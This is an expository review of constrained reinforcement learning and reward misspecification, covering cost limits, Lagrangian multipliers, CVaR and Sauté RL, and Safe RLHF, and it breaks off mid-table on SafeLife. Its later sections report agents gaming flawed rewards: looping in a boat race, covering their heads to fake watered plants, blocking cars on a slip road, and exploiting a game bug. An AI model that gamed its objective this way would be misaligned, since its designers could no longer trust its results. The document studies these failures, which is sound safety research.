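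Agents trained with no limit can also incur a lot of cost for little or no benefit. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated underwater vehicles to hold a position or follow a path, and treated the electrical power of the thrusters as the cost. Across three vehicles and four tasks, PPO-Lagrangian agents used 14% to 65% less power than agents trained on the task alone. The largest saving was for a vehicle with tilting propellers, which followed a spiral on 834 watts instead of 2,378. It succeeded in 100% of test episodes instead of 99%, and its return was almost the same (504 against 513). The unconstrained agent used the extra power because nothing in its training discouraged it.

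Only one of the twelve combinations showed a clear loss. When the same vehicle had to hover at a fixed point, its power use fell by 61% and its success rate fell from 71% to 56%. Wang and colleagues also plotted the multiplier during training. It rose while the vehicle was over its power budget, then fell and levelled off once the vehicle had learned to stay within it. The paper does not give the budgets in watts, so readers cannot check how close the vehicles' final power use was to them.

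### Agents that finish inside the limit

Fan and colleagues claim that standard gradient-based methods often settle well inside the limit and so earn less return than the limit allows. They tested this on the Goal task with eight hazard zones and one vase. Besides average reward and cost, they measured the distance between cost and the limit, |J_C − d|, which they believe nobody in the field had reported before. They compared their own Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient with CRPO and ESPO. CRPO takes a step to raise return when cost is within the limit and a step to lower cost when it isn't. ESPO combines the directions that would improve return and cost into a single update.

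Fan and colleagues' method had the highest reward and stayed closest to the limit, while CRPO and ESPO finished well below it. This is weak evidence for a claim about standard methods in general, because the experiment covers one task and includes no Lagrangian method. Fan and colleagues say that it does not establish a ranking across environments. On the same task, Spoor and colleagues' adaptive multiplier finished at a cost of 25.5 ± 0.6, which leaves no unused cost to recover. Fan and colleagues' method also pushes cost towards the limit from both sides, so its closeness to the limit is not evidence of what other policies do.

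Better support comes from *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page for OmniSafe, a software library for constrained reinforcement learning. The page lists final returns and costs for 14 tasks after 10 million training steps, all with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was between 3 and 14 on five of the six velocity tasks and ranged from 14 to 56 on the eight driving tasks. CPO finished below the limit on all six velocity tasks and above it on all eight driving tasks.

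Four of the velocity tasks appear in both studies, and both used PPO-Lagrangian from the same library with the same limit.

| Task | OmniSafe: cost | OmniSafe: return | Spoor and colleagues: cost | Spoor and colleagues: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 14.0 | 962 | 24.5 | 1,683 |
| Walker2d | 13.5 | 2,982 | 22.6 | 3,128 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.4 | 2,946 | 22.3 | 2,746 |
| Ant | 12.1 | 3,262 | 27.8 | 3,387 |

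Spoor and colleagues trained for three and a half times as long as OmniSafe and rescaled the effects of reward and cost on the network's weights. The best permitted policy should be the same in both studies, yet final costs differ by a factor of between about 1.7 and 6. On three of the four tasks the returns are within about 7% of each other, so a large part of the additional cost produced little or no extra return. One possible reason OmniSafe's costs were lower is that its multipliers rose too far early in training and had not come down by the end.

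OmniSafe also tested agents that have no multiplier. Their episodes end as soon as the robot has used up its permitted cost, so it loses the reward from the remaining steps. On Ant, the TRPO version of this method had a return of 3,053 at a cost of 0.4, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 3,042 at a cost of 19.5. On Humanoid, the early-ending agents had a cost of 0.00 and a return about 3% to 5% below that of the Lagrangian agents. The early-ending agents left nearly the whole limit unused and lost little or no return, so a Lagrangian agent that finishes near a cost of 25 on the same task is probably not there because the extra cost earns it much more return.

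On the driving tasks, both versions of the same method finished with a cost of 25.00 ± 0.00 on five of the eight tasks. Even an agent that balanced risk and reward perfectly would vary a little from one episode to the next. These robots probably reached the limit in every episode, and the rule then stopped them. Since they could not exceed 25, the figure doesn't measure how carefully they approached it.

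### Agents that finish above the limit

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested each finished policy on 100 new episodes, again with a cost limit of 25. On the Goal task that Fan and colleagues used, SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and a related method called FOCOPS had returns of about 25 and average costs of 47 to 52. PPO-Lagrangian had a lower return of 10.2 and an average cost of 55. Only CPO averaged less than the limit, with a cost of 19, but its return was just 2.9. On two harder driving tasks, average costs ranged from 51 to 87.

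OmniSafe's TRPO agent, which had no cost limit, had a return of 27.2 and a cost of 46 on the same Goal task. Tetteh and Fleming's TRPO-Lagrangian agents had results close to those of this unconstrained agent, with a return of 25.7 and a cost of 47.

At least two things could explain the gap between these results and Spoor and colleagues' 25.5. First, the policy draws each action at random from a bell curve during training, and the multiplier responds to the cost of those random actions. When Tetteh and Fleming ran the finished policies, the robot always took the action at the centre of the curve. This is a slightly different policy, and the multiplier never regulated its cost. Second, training may not have brought the cost down to the limit. Tetteh and Fleming's results can't distinguish between these explanations, and they rest on only one to four training runs for each combination of algorithm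 and task.

In other cases, the cost exceeded the limit even during training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports results for a variant of PPO-Lagrangian on FormulaOne, a simulated racing task. Its cost, averaged over the last ten rounds of training, was 42.5 under a limit of 15 and 43.8 under a limit of 25, a difference of only about 1 for limits 10 apart. The cost also exceeded a limit of 35. These runs lasted only a million steps. The comparison between limits is rough, because there was one run each at 15 and 35, and those runs differed from the runs at 25 in another training setting.

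The PID multiplier in Spoor and colleagues' study provides a better-controlled case. On Goal, agents trained with it finished at a cost of 27.5 ± 2.1 under a limit of 10, while those trained with the standard adaptive multiplier finished at 9.1 ± 2.5. Under a limit of 25, the PID agents finished at 30.8 ± 2.0. The likely cause is that the PID multiplier rose too slowly. Spoor and colleagues estimate that a limit of 10 on this task requires a multiplier of about 4.7. The PID multiplier started at 1, and its integral constant was 0.0001. If it was updated once every 20,000 steps, there were 1,750 updates in the run. An excess cost of 17.5 at each update would raise the multiplier by only 17.5 × 1,750 × 0.0001, or about 3, to a final value of roughly 4. The standard multiplier's step size was 0.035, which is 350 times the PID multiplier's integral constant.

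### An edge-seeking policy or a thermostat

These results can be read in two ways. The trained policy may itself aim for the limit, having learned how much cost is allowed and incurring that much because cost brings return. Or the multiplier may have pushed cost back towards the limit during training, and the finished network merely keeps the behaviour it had when training stopped.

The multiplier can push cost down but not up, so it holds cost at the limit only if something else, mostly reward, keeps pushing cost up. An air conditioner likewise holds a room at a set temperature only if something else, such as the sun, keeps warming it. Reward therefore plays a part in the thermostat interpretation too, but it acts by changing the weights, and the network need not represent the limit or compare its options.

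Both readings predict the most frequently reported result, an average cost near the limit, so that result is not evidence for one over the other. The same is true of the finding that cost follows the limit when an experimenter raises the limit from 10 to 25 and trains new agents.

The contrast between fixed and adaptive multipliers shows that the limit enters training through the multiplier's adjustments. It doesn't settle the matter in favour of the thermostat, because an agent with a fixed multiplier never receives any information about the limit, so its failure to settle there doesn't show whether policies seek the limit by themselves. Even a perfect maximiser of J_R − λJ_C would miss a cost of 25 if λ were slightly wrong, as the two-route example shows.

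The comparison between the two adaptive multipliers on Goal is stronger evidence. Both used the same task, limit, network and learning algorithm, so the best permitted policy was the same. The difference between their costs, 9.1 and 27.5 under a limit of 10, must therefore come from how the multipliers were adjusted. The slower run would probably have reached the limit with more training, as someone who favours the edge-seeking reading could point out, but the multiplier would still have had to bring the policy there.

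The design of the networks also supports this. Ray and colleagues used feedforward networks, which have no memory and respond only to the current sensor readings. Halfway through an episode, nothing in the network records whether the robot has incurred a cost of 5 or 40, so the robot can't become more cautious when the total is high or take more risks when it is low. At most, its weights can contain a fixed trade-off between speed and hazards that happens to average a cost of 25 on the floors it trained on. If a designer doubled the number of hazard zones without retraining the robot, we would expect its cost to rise, and nothing in the robot would bring it back to 25.

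It is also possible to test whether a finished agent does as well as a constrained maximiser would. The harder Goal task for the Point robot has more hazards, and collisions with vases also count as cost. In OmniSafe's results, unconstrained PPO had a return of 25.5 at a cost of 159 on this task. A robot that stood still would earn nothing and, provided that it started clear of the hazards, cost nothing. Driving like the unconstrained agent in 15.7% of episodes and standing still in the others would therefore give:

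J_C = 0.157 × 159 ≈ 25

J_R = 0.157 × 25.5 ≈ 4.0

PPO-Lagrangian had a return of only 2.0 at a cost of 41, so this crude mixture would have both a higher return and a lower cost. TRPO-Lagrangian did slightly better than the mixture, with a return of 4.6 at a cost of 26.

The test isn't entirely fair to the trained agents. A network without memory could not easily follow the mixture, because it would have to remember whether it was in a reckless episode or an idle one. The results also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 3.9 around PPO-Lagrangian's return. But a policy that had learned to get as much return as possible from its permitted cost should at least match a robot that drives recklessly in one episode in six and does nothing in the rest.

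The best evidence for the edge-seeking reading comes from an agent with a different design. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives the policy the cost limit as an input and a running account of its reward and cost so far, both of which a standard robot lacks. The agent trains with different limits and learns a suitable multiplier for each. A user can then set any limit within the training range without retraining the agent.

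The test used the Car robot on the Goal task, with five training runs and 1,000 episodes for each. The same network earned more return under higher limits. At one limit setting, a version constrained only on average had an average cost slightly below the limit. No multiplier operates after training, so the network itself must adjust its behaviour when the limit changes.

Even this does not show that the agent compares plans. It would get the same results from a reflex, such as cutting through hazard zones while plenty of the limit remains and driving round them once it is nearly used up. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained the network on the range of limits they expected it to meet, so it had practised the adjustments it later made. A harder test would be a limit far outside that range, such as 200 for a robot that had practised only with limits up to 50. A robot that worked out the consequences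 of its routes could adapt, whereas one with learned reflexes might go on driving as if the limit were 50.

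## What a limit on average cost allows in single episodes

A robot with an average cost of 25 complies with a limit of 25, whatever happens in any one episode. Three robots could do this in different ways. A steady robot has a cost of 25 in every episode. An alternating robot has a cost of 50 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest, like the even mix in the two-route example. A third robot stays out of the hazard zones in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth parked inside one.

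| | Steady robot | Alternating robot | Parked robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 0% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 50 | 500 |
| Worst episode | 25 | 50 | 1,000 |

The limit does restrict single episodes a little. Cost is never negative, so if the average is 25, at most 25/x of episodes can have a cost of x or more (Markov's inequality). At most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can have a cost of 1,000, so the parked robot is as extreme as the limit permits.

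### Consecutive unsafe steps

Two episodes with the same cost can also differ in how much harm they do. A robot may clip the edges of hazard zones in 25 separate steps or stay inside one zone for 25 consecutive steps, and both episodes have a cost of 25. The consecutive steps are probably much worse if the zone stands for a hot surface, but the separate steps may be worse if each entry risks startling somebody.

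Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that ignoring this difference can lead to riskier behaviour. They propose a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which averages the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode. An episode with 25 separate unsafe steps contributes 1 to the average, while one with 25 in a row contributes 25.

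They used the metric to compare five algorithms during training, on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and a small task called Circle2D. In some comparisons, one algorithm had longer unsafe runs than another even though its total cost was the same or lower, so ranking the algorithms by total cost alone would not have shown this difference.

Few later papers seem to have used the metric. Readers also can't calculate it from most published results, because tables like OmniSafe's give only the average cost and its spread. A designer who cares about long runs could build them into the cost function instead, for example by assigning cost only to the sixth and later steps of each run. The robot's actions would then need to depend on how long it has been inside the zone, which a network without memory cannot work out from current sensor readings.

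### Stricter limits and what they rule out

A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens. In the version that *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold η must stay below ε:

Pr(Σ c_t > η) < ε

With η = 25 and ε = 5%, this rules out the alternating robot. It allows the parked robot, because it doesn't limit how far an episode can exceed the threshold.

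*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a different chance constraint, under which the robot must stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. If the safe set is the floor outside the hazard zones and δ is 5%, the parked robot passes again, but the steady robot fails because it enters a zone in every episode.

A limit on average cost can enforce this kind of constraint, but only by being much stricter than necessary. The probability that an episode has at least one unsafe step is never higher than the average number of unsafe steps per episode, so a limit of 0.05 guarantees that at least 95% of episodes have none. The parked robot meets the chance constraint even though its average cost is 500 times that limit. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the chance constraint with a limit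 on the average share of time spent outside the safe set. Meeting this limit is necessary for safety but not sufficient, so the method adds a margin to the limit to keep the robot safe up to a chosen time.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures how bad the worst episodes are. At level α it is the average cost of the worst 1 − α of episodes, which has the formula

CVaR_α(X) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(X − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

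where X is the cost of an episode. For the parked robot with α = 0.95, the minimum is at ν = 0, which gives 25/0.05 = 500. A CVaR limit of 25 therefore rejects both the parked and the alternating robot. Some offsetting remains possible within the worst 5%. For example, a robot could have a cost of 45 in 1% of episodes as long as the next worst 4% had a cost of no more than 20.

A stricter limit applies to every episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as a requirement that the total cost stays within the threshold with probability 1, and only the steady robot meets this requirement.

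Other limits apply to single states or steps. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a ban on visiting unsafe states from a limit on the cost of each step. Under the step-wise limit in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), low cost at one step cannot offset excess cost at another. If the limit for each step is below 1, no robot may enter a hazard zone, so all three fail.

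*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly et al., 2026) limits the largest cost in an episode. This changes nothing for hazard zones, where every unsafe step costs 1. It matters when the cost varies, for example with the force of a collision. A peak limit would then allow any number of light touches but not a single hard blow.

A limit that must hold in every episode or at every step may be impossible to meet. On a randomly generated floor, the robot might start inside a hazard zone or have no clear route to the goal. The robot can still meet a limit on average cost if only a few floors are like this, but it breaks a limit that must hold with probability 1 on the first such floor.

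### Carrying the remaining budget

To obey a limit in every episode, a robot needs to know how much of its permitted cost it has already used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the policy this information as an extra input z, the share of the budget that remains. Without discounting, it follows

z_0 = 1, z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t / d

With d = 25, ten unsafe steps reduce z to 0.6. If z falls below zero, a fixed penalty n replaces the reward at every later step. This rule turns the robot's task into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with no constraint and no multiplier. As n grows, the best achievable score approaches that of the problem in which no episode may exceed the budget.

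One test of the method used a double pendulum, a jointed pole that the agent has to keep balanced. The cost depends on how close the lower part of the pole is to an unsafe angle, and the limit was 40 per episode. With n = 1,000, the average cost was 38.2, and nine episodes out of ten had a cost between 37.1 and 39.4. This agent therefore stayed just inside its limit in almost every episode as well as on average.

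TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO also met the limit on average, but their costs varied much more. According to Sootla and colleagues, these agents learned to put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. Some of their episodes resembled those of an agent with no limit.

Without the method's penalty, the agent behaved much like an unconstrained one. When it had the penalty but not the extra input, it left more of its budget unused and did worse at the task, because an agent that cannot observe how much of its budget it has used has to be cautious all the time.

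### The price in return

Sootla and colleagues also compared methods on a robot arm called Reacher, with a budget of 10, and on a simplified Goal task, with a budget of 20. In the Goal task, the robot starts at a random position, the unsafe region lies near the goal, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. They kept the region in one place so that every episode could be solved. All the agents in the table used TRPO. The table gives the average cost and the 90th and 99th percentiles.

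| Method | Goal: return | Goal: cost | Reacher: return | Reacher: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.89 | 16.2 / 52 / 55 | −60.85 | 18.2 / 19.1 / 19.4 |
| Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.2 / 52 / 55 | −61.15 | 6.4 / 12.4 / 14.9 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 / 52 / 58 | −60.88 | 10.0 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2.90 | 0.9 / 0 / 33 | −60.91 | 7.8 / 13.9 / 17.4 |
| Sauté | 2.77 | 0.2 / 0 / 0 | −61.35 | 4.5 / 8.8 / 9.1 |

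On Goal, Sauté's return was about 6% below the Lagrangian agent's. It used almost none of its cost budget of 20, unlike on the double pendulum, probably because crossing the region incurs a cost of about 50, so a robot that may never exceed 20 has to go round. The CVaR agent's return was closer to the Lagrangian agent's, but its cost was 33 or more in at least 1% of episodes. On Reacher, its worst costs were higher than the ordinary Lagrangian agent's, although its limit was meant to control them.

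These improvements came with little loss of return, but the loss was larger on OmniSafe's 14 tasks. Its benchmark combines Sauté and the adaptive multiplier with both PPO and TRPO, which gives 28 comparisons. Sauté had the lower return in 27 of them. With PPO, its return was 9% lower on the Ant running task and 46% lower on the easier Goal task for the Point robot. Its return was negative on all four button tasks. Sauté also didn't always keep within the limit. With PPO, its average cost on the Car robot's two button tasks was 52 and 47 under a limit of 25, so some episodes must have far exceeded 25. The guarantee covers the optimal policy, and these agents were far from optimal.

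However, a cap on each episode does not always lower the return. Agents whose episodes end once they have used up the limit did better than TRPO-Lagrangian on six of the eight driving tasks. On the harder Goal task for the Point robot, their return was 8.6, compared with 4.6 for TRPO-Lagrangian. An ideal maximiser could not do worse under the average limit than under the cap, because the average limit is looser. The comparison somewhat favours the capped agents, since ending an episode stops the cost count even if the robot is still inside a zone.

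### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Some developers also train language models under a limit on average cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a cost model that scores how harmful each answer is. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the training problem in the same form as the robot's, with an adaptive multiplier to enforce a limit on average cost. A further term keeps the model close to its starting version.

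*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". Its cost model gives safe answers a score of zero or less and unsafe answers a positive score. If a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, its average cost is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though half of its answers are unsafe. Offsetting can go further here than with hazard zones, because one very safe answer can cancel several unsafe ones, whereas a robot's cost cannot fall below zero.

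The proposed alternative, RePO, replaces each cost with max(c, 0), so every safe answer counts as zero, however safe it is. The average must then be exactly zero, which only a model with no unsafe answers can achieve. No model can get below this limit, so Slater's condition fails and the usual argument for a Lagrange multiplier no longer applies. RePO uses a penalty weight that rises while unsafe answers remain and never falls.

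Peng and colleagues trained two small language models and scored their answers with the same cost model that they had used in training.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: average cost | Alpaca-7B: safe answers | Llama3.2-3B: average cost | Llama3.2-3B: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | −12.43 | 91.5% |

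After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well within the limit, but 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced this to 9%. It also lowered the average cost substantially, so part of the gain may come from stronger pressure towards safety in general. The Alpaca comparison is more even, because the average costs differ by only 1.35. There, the share of unsafe answers fell from 9.4% with Safe RLHF to 3.9% with RePO. RePO also scored higher than Safe RLHF on helpfulness for both models. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, it rated only 72% of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's answers safe, but still preferred RePO to Safe RLHF on safety.

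*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. But the constraint still applies to expected harm, so a model could satisfy it and still give some very harmful answers. A more direct remedy is to constrain cases separately instead of pooling them. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) do this for each budget size in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*.

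### Exploiting the average or going undiscouraged

Uneven costs across episodes have two possible explanations. The policy may exploit the average by accepting high cost in episodes where this brings high reward and keeping cost low in others. Or its behaviour may have been uneven anyway, and training did not even it out because the limit applied only to the average.

Under a limit on average cost, an ideal maximiser would incur more cost on floors where a shortcut is worth more. With a multiplier of 0.12, it would enter a hazard zone on every floor where a unit of cost brings more than 0.12 of return, and on no others.

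The simplified Goal task suggests the other explanation. The unconstrained agent had the same pattern of costs as the Lagrangian one, with an average below 20 and a 90% level of 52. Its costs would fit a robot that drives straight to the goal and happens to cross the unsafe region from about three in ten starting positions. Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the unconstrained agent's average cost, so the limit hardly restricted the Lagrangian agent and gave it little to exploit.

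In Reacher, by contrast, the limit seems to have made costs less even. Without a limit, costs were nearly uniform, at 18 to 19. Under the Lagrangian method, the average fell to 6.4, but the 99% level was still 14.9. However, the Lagrangian agents had not converged on this task, and the figures come from training data, so differences between training runs, or swings within one, could produce the same spread. The double pendulum is better evidence of exploitation, because cost there depended on the starting position. That evidence would be stronger if the high costs came from the starting positions where incurring cost brought the most reward, but the paper does not report whether they did.

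In the language-model results, Safe RLHF left the Alpaca model's average cost 12.5 below the limit, and its helpfulness score was lower than before training. If the model had been trading safety on some prompts for helpfulness on others, its average cost should have been closer to the limit. Peng and colleagues also began training from a model that met the average limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and training under that limit did not make it any safer. This is consistent with training that did nothing to discourage unsafe answers.

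A cleaner test would vary the share of harmless episodes available to offset costly ones. Suppose a robot trained only on hazardous floors, with an average limit of 25, has an average cost of 25. The experimenter then trains a new robot under the same limit, but half of its floors have no hazards. The limit now permits an average cost of 50 on the hazardous floors. If the new robot's cost on those floors rises towards 50, the harmless floors are offsetting the increase. If it stays at about 25, there is no sign that the robot is exploiting the average. A third robot, trained on the mixture with a limit on every episode, would show whether the change of floors alone affects cost. The same test would work for a language model if the experimenter added harmless prompts and counted the unsafe answers to the original ones.

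Even a rise to 50 could result from the training process, because harmless floors lower the average cost, which lowers the multiplier. The robot need not track its costs across episodes, and a standard robot could not. To test whether a robot does this, an experimenter would have to train one that receives its average cost over past episodes as an input, then change that input by hand and see whether the robot takes more risks when the input is low.

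## Do trained agents exploit harms that the cost function leaves out?

A robot that knocks over vases under a limit on hazards may be replacing a forbidden shortcut, or it may just be clumsy. An experiment on uncounted harm can have three outcomes:

- Indifference: the agent causes the uncounted harm about equally often whether or not the designer penalises a neighbouring one.
- Displacement: the agent causes the uncounted harm more often once the designer penalises the neighbouring one.
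- Close substitution: the agent replaces the penalised act with a variant that serves the same purpose and escapes the penalty.

Only displacement and close substitution support the argument about maximisers. We would expect indifference from almost any training process, because an agent can't learn to avoid a harm from a signal that omits it.

### The vase and the pillar in Safety Gym

Safety Gym already contains most of what such a test needs. In six of its 18 constrained tasks, the robot may hit an object at no cost. These six are the easier goal task, where the object is a vase, and the easier box-pushing task, where it is a pillar, each with three different robots. Collisions with these objects count as cost only in the harder versions. Later work has kept this arrangement. For example, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*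 (2024) defines safety in the easier goal task as staying out of hazard zones, and includes avoiding collisions only in the harder one.

There seems to be no published count of how often trained robots hit the vase or pillar that carries no penalty, or of how this changes when the designer tightens the limit on hazards. One reason may be that Safety Gym produces a separate cost signal only for objects that carry a constraint, so the easier tasks don't record these collisions. The harder tasks don't record them separately either, because Ray and colleagues combined all unsafe contact into a single cost.

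Measuring this would take little extra work. An experimenter could train three groups of robots: one with no limit, one with a limit on hazards, and one with limits on both hazards and vase contact. The vase constraint would be switched on in the simulator for all three groups, so that vase contact is recorded at every step, but the second group's training algorithm would receive only the hazard signal. Displacement would mean that the second group hits the vase more often than the first. If the third group avoids the vase and earns the same return as the second, then the second group gained nothing by hitting it.

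Even if harm shifts to something the cost function leaves out, the agent may not be seeking it out. A robot that stays out of the hazard zones spends more time on the rest of the floor, where the vase stands. Suppose vase contact rises from 4% of episodes to 7%. The experimenter could mark a patch of bare floor the size of the vase and count how often the robot crosses it. If crossings also rise from 4% to 7%, the robot treats the vase like bare floor, so the penalty has increased the harm but the robot has not sought out the vase. If crossings rise to 12%, the robot is steering round the vase at least some of the time.

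Displacement is unlikely to appear in the standard task. Each layout has only one vase, and the robot has to push it aside, so driving through it is unlikely to be faster than driving over bare floor. Safety Gym lets users choose the number of objects and where they may appear, so an experimenter could fill the gaps between hazard zones with vases. The fastest route that avoids the hazards would then go through the vases. If robots trained on these floors with a hazard limit still hit no more vases than robots trained without one, even though hitting more would raise their return, that would be evidence against the argument for agents of this kind.

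The pillar is less useful. It doesn't move, so a collision mostly stops the robot or the box, and frequent collisions would suggest clumsiness.

### Agents that ignore what the reward omits

Other experiments have measured hidden harm directly. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind built a set of grids no larger than 10 by 10 cells. Each grid has a visible reward that trains the agent and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. In several grids, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The researchers trained agents with A2C, a policy-gradient method, and Rainbow, an extension of DQN. They ran each for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

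In one grid, a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so that the agent could push it back. The hidden score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall, but the visible reward deducts nothing. Both types of agent ignored whether the box could be moved back. No agent was penalised for a related harm, so a penalty could not have pushed them towards this one, and the result shows indifference.

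Another grid is a boat race, in which the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in a clockwise direction. The designers want it to complete laps. Both types of agent instead moved back and forth over an arrow, which earns as much as racing. An ideal maximiser would have no preference between the two, so this is another case of indifference. The agents may have moved back and forth because it is easier to learn.

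In a third grid, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes all the plants look watered. The visible reward therefore favours the unwanted behaviour, and both types of agent learned it. By the three-way test, they were indifferent to whether the plants were really wet. This is a small example of edge instantiation, although the designers put the bucket there on purpose. The result doesn't show what an agent does after a prohibition, because nobody had forbidden the agents any other way of cheating.

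Leike and colleagues expected these failures because neither algorithm has any way to account for a score it never receives. They argue that the tests are still fair, since designers of real systems will also leave things out of the reward.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of these grids to test whether an agent can work out the missing rule. The agents receive a written description of the layout and available actions, with no mention of safety. In one grid, picking up an item earns 5 points but makes 90% of later actions random, and the description mentions only the points. Five more tasks pose the same problems in realistic work, such as migrating a database or handling support tickets.

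A one-bit signal indicates that something was dangerous but not what it was. The experiment is therefore closer to Armstrong's proposal for learned patches than to a test of displacement. It could test displacement if the signal covered one danger but not a similar one, like a rule against hitting white vases that leaves out blue ones.

### Larger networks, longer training and finer control

Agents that are indifferent to omitted harms may do more damage as they become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using four simulations: motorway traffic, restrictions during an epidemic, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari flying game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them and scored the agents on the reward they had intended. In their main experiment, they varied the size of the agents'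 networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it dropped sharply at a particular network size as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this sharp change a phase transition.

| Flaw in the reward | Cases | Intended reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
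| Goal omitted or measured differently | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only part of the road monitored | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, but the reward measures average speed. Small networks let their cars join, which slows the other traffic a little. Larger networks stop their cars on the slip road. Average speed rises because there are many more cars on the motorway than on the slip road, but the stopped cars never finish their journeys and the average journey takes longer.

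The epidemic simulation is closest to the uncounted vase, because its reward covers public health and the economy but omits the political harm of restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before intensive-care wards began to fill. They kept illness and the average level of restrictions low, but the public would have seen strict rules with little visible reason for them.

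In the diabetes simulation the change was gradual. Larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk by giving more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall, even after counting the savings from the emergency visits it prevented.

Pan and colleagues also varied other capabilities. In Riverraid, they trained agents on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Longer training first raised and then lowered the intended reward, whereas using larger networks had not lowered it. In the traffic simulation, agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same flawed reward as agents with coarse control, but less of the intended reward. Stronger exploitation can't easily explain this, because finer control didn't noticeably raise the flawed reward. The agents may have drifted among policies that scored equally well on it.

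Greater capability sometimes led to better results. When agents in the game Riverraid were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also scored more of the points the designers wanted. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

All nine cases count as indifference by the three-way test, because Pan and colleagues changed the agents' capabilities and kept the reward the same. The case with partial monitoring comes closest to displacement. Pan and colleagues compare it to a city that monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. To show displacement, an experimenter would have to train agents with and without the monitoring and find more congestion on the unmonitored roads with it.

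The sudden shifts support the view that the argument can hold to a greater or lesser degree. They also limit what a vase experiment could prove, because a larger network might show displacement even if a small one did not.

Detecting such a shift without the intended reward is difficult. Pan and colleagues compared each agent's choice of actions with a trusted smaller agent's. One version of this test gave a randomly chosen problematic agent a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one 89% of the time in a traffic task, but 45% of the time in the epidemic simulation, which is slightly worse than guessing. Every version they tried did poorly in at least one case.

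### Penalties that created a new harm

SafeLife, a grid game for studying side effects, allows a more direct test of displacement. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents with and without a penalty and measured two kinds of damage separately.

The game uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. The agent can add or remove living cells. In building tasks it earns 3 points for each cell it creates in a marked area, and in removal tasks it earns 1 point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns earn no points and are easy to destroy by accident. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

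The side-effect score measures how much the board at the end of an episode differs from how it would have developed without the agent. A score of zero means no difference. For yellow cells, chance alone produces a score of about 0.1.

The agents with no penalty did a lot of damage. Their side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, as they learned to concentrate on the task, but getting better at the task after that did not make them safer. Wainwright and Eckersley then added a simple penalty. The agent loses λ points whenever a cell changes from its starting state and gets them back if it restores the cell. The results for the removal task with spawners were as follows:

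| Penalty λ | Task completed | Steps per level | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
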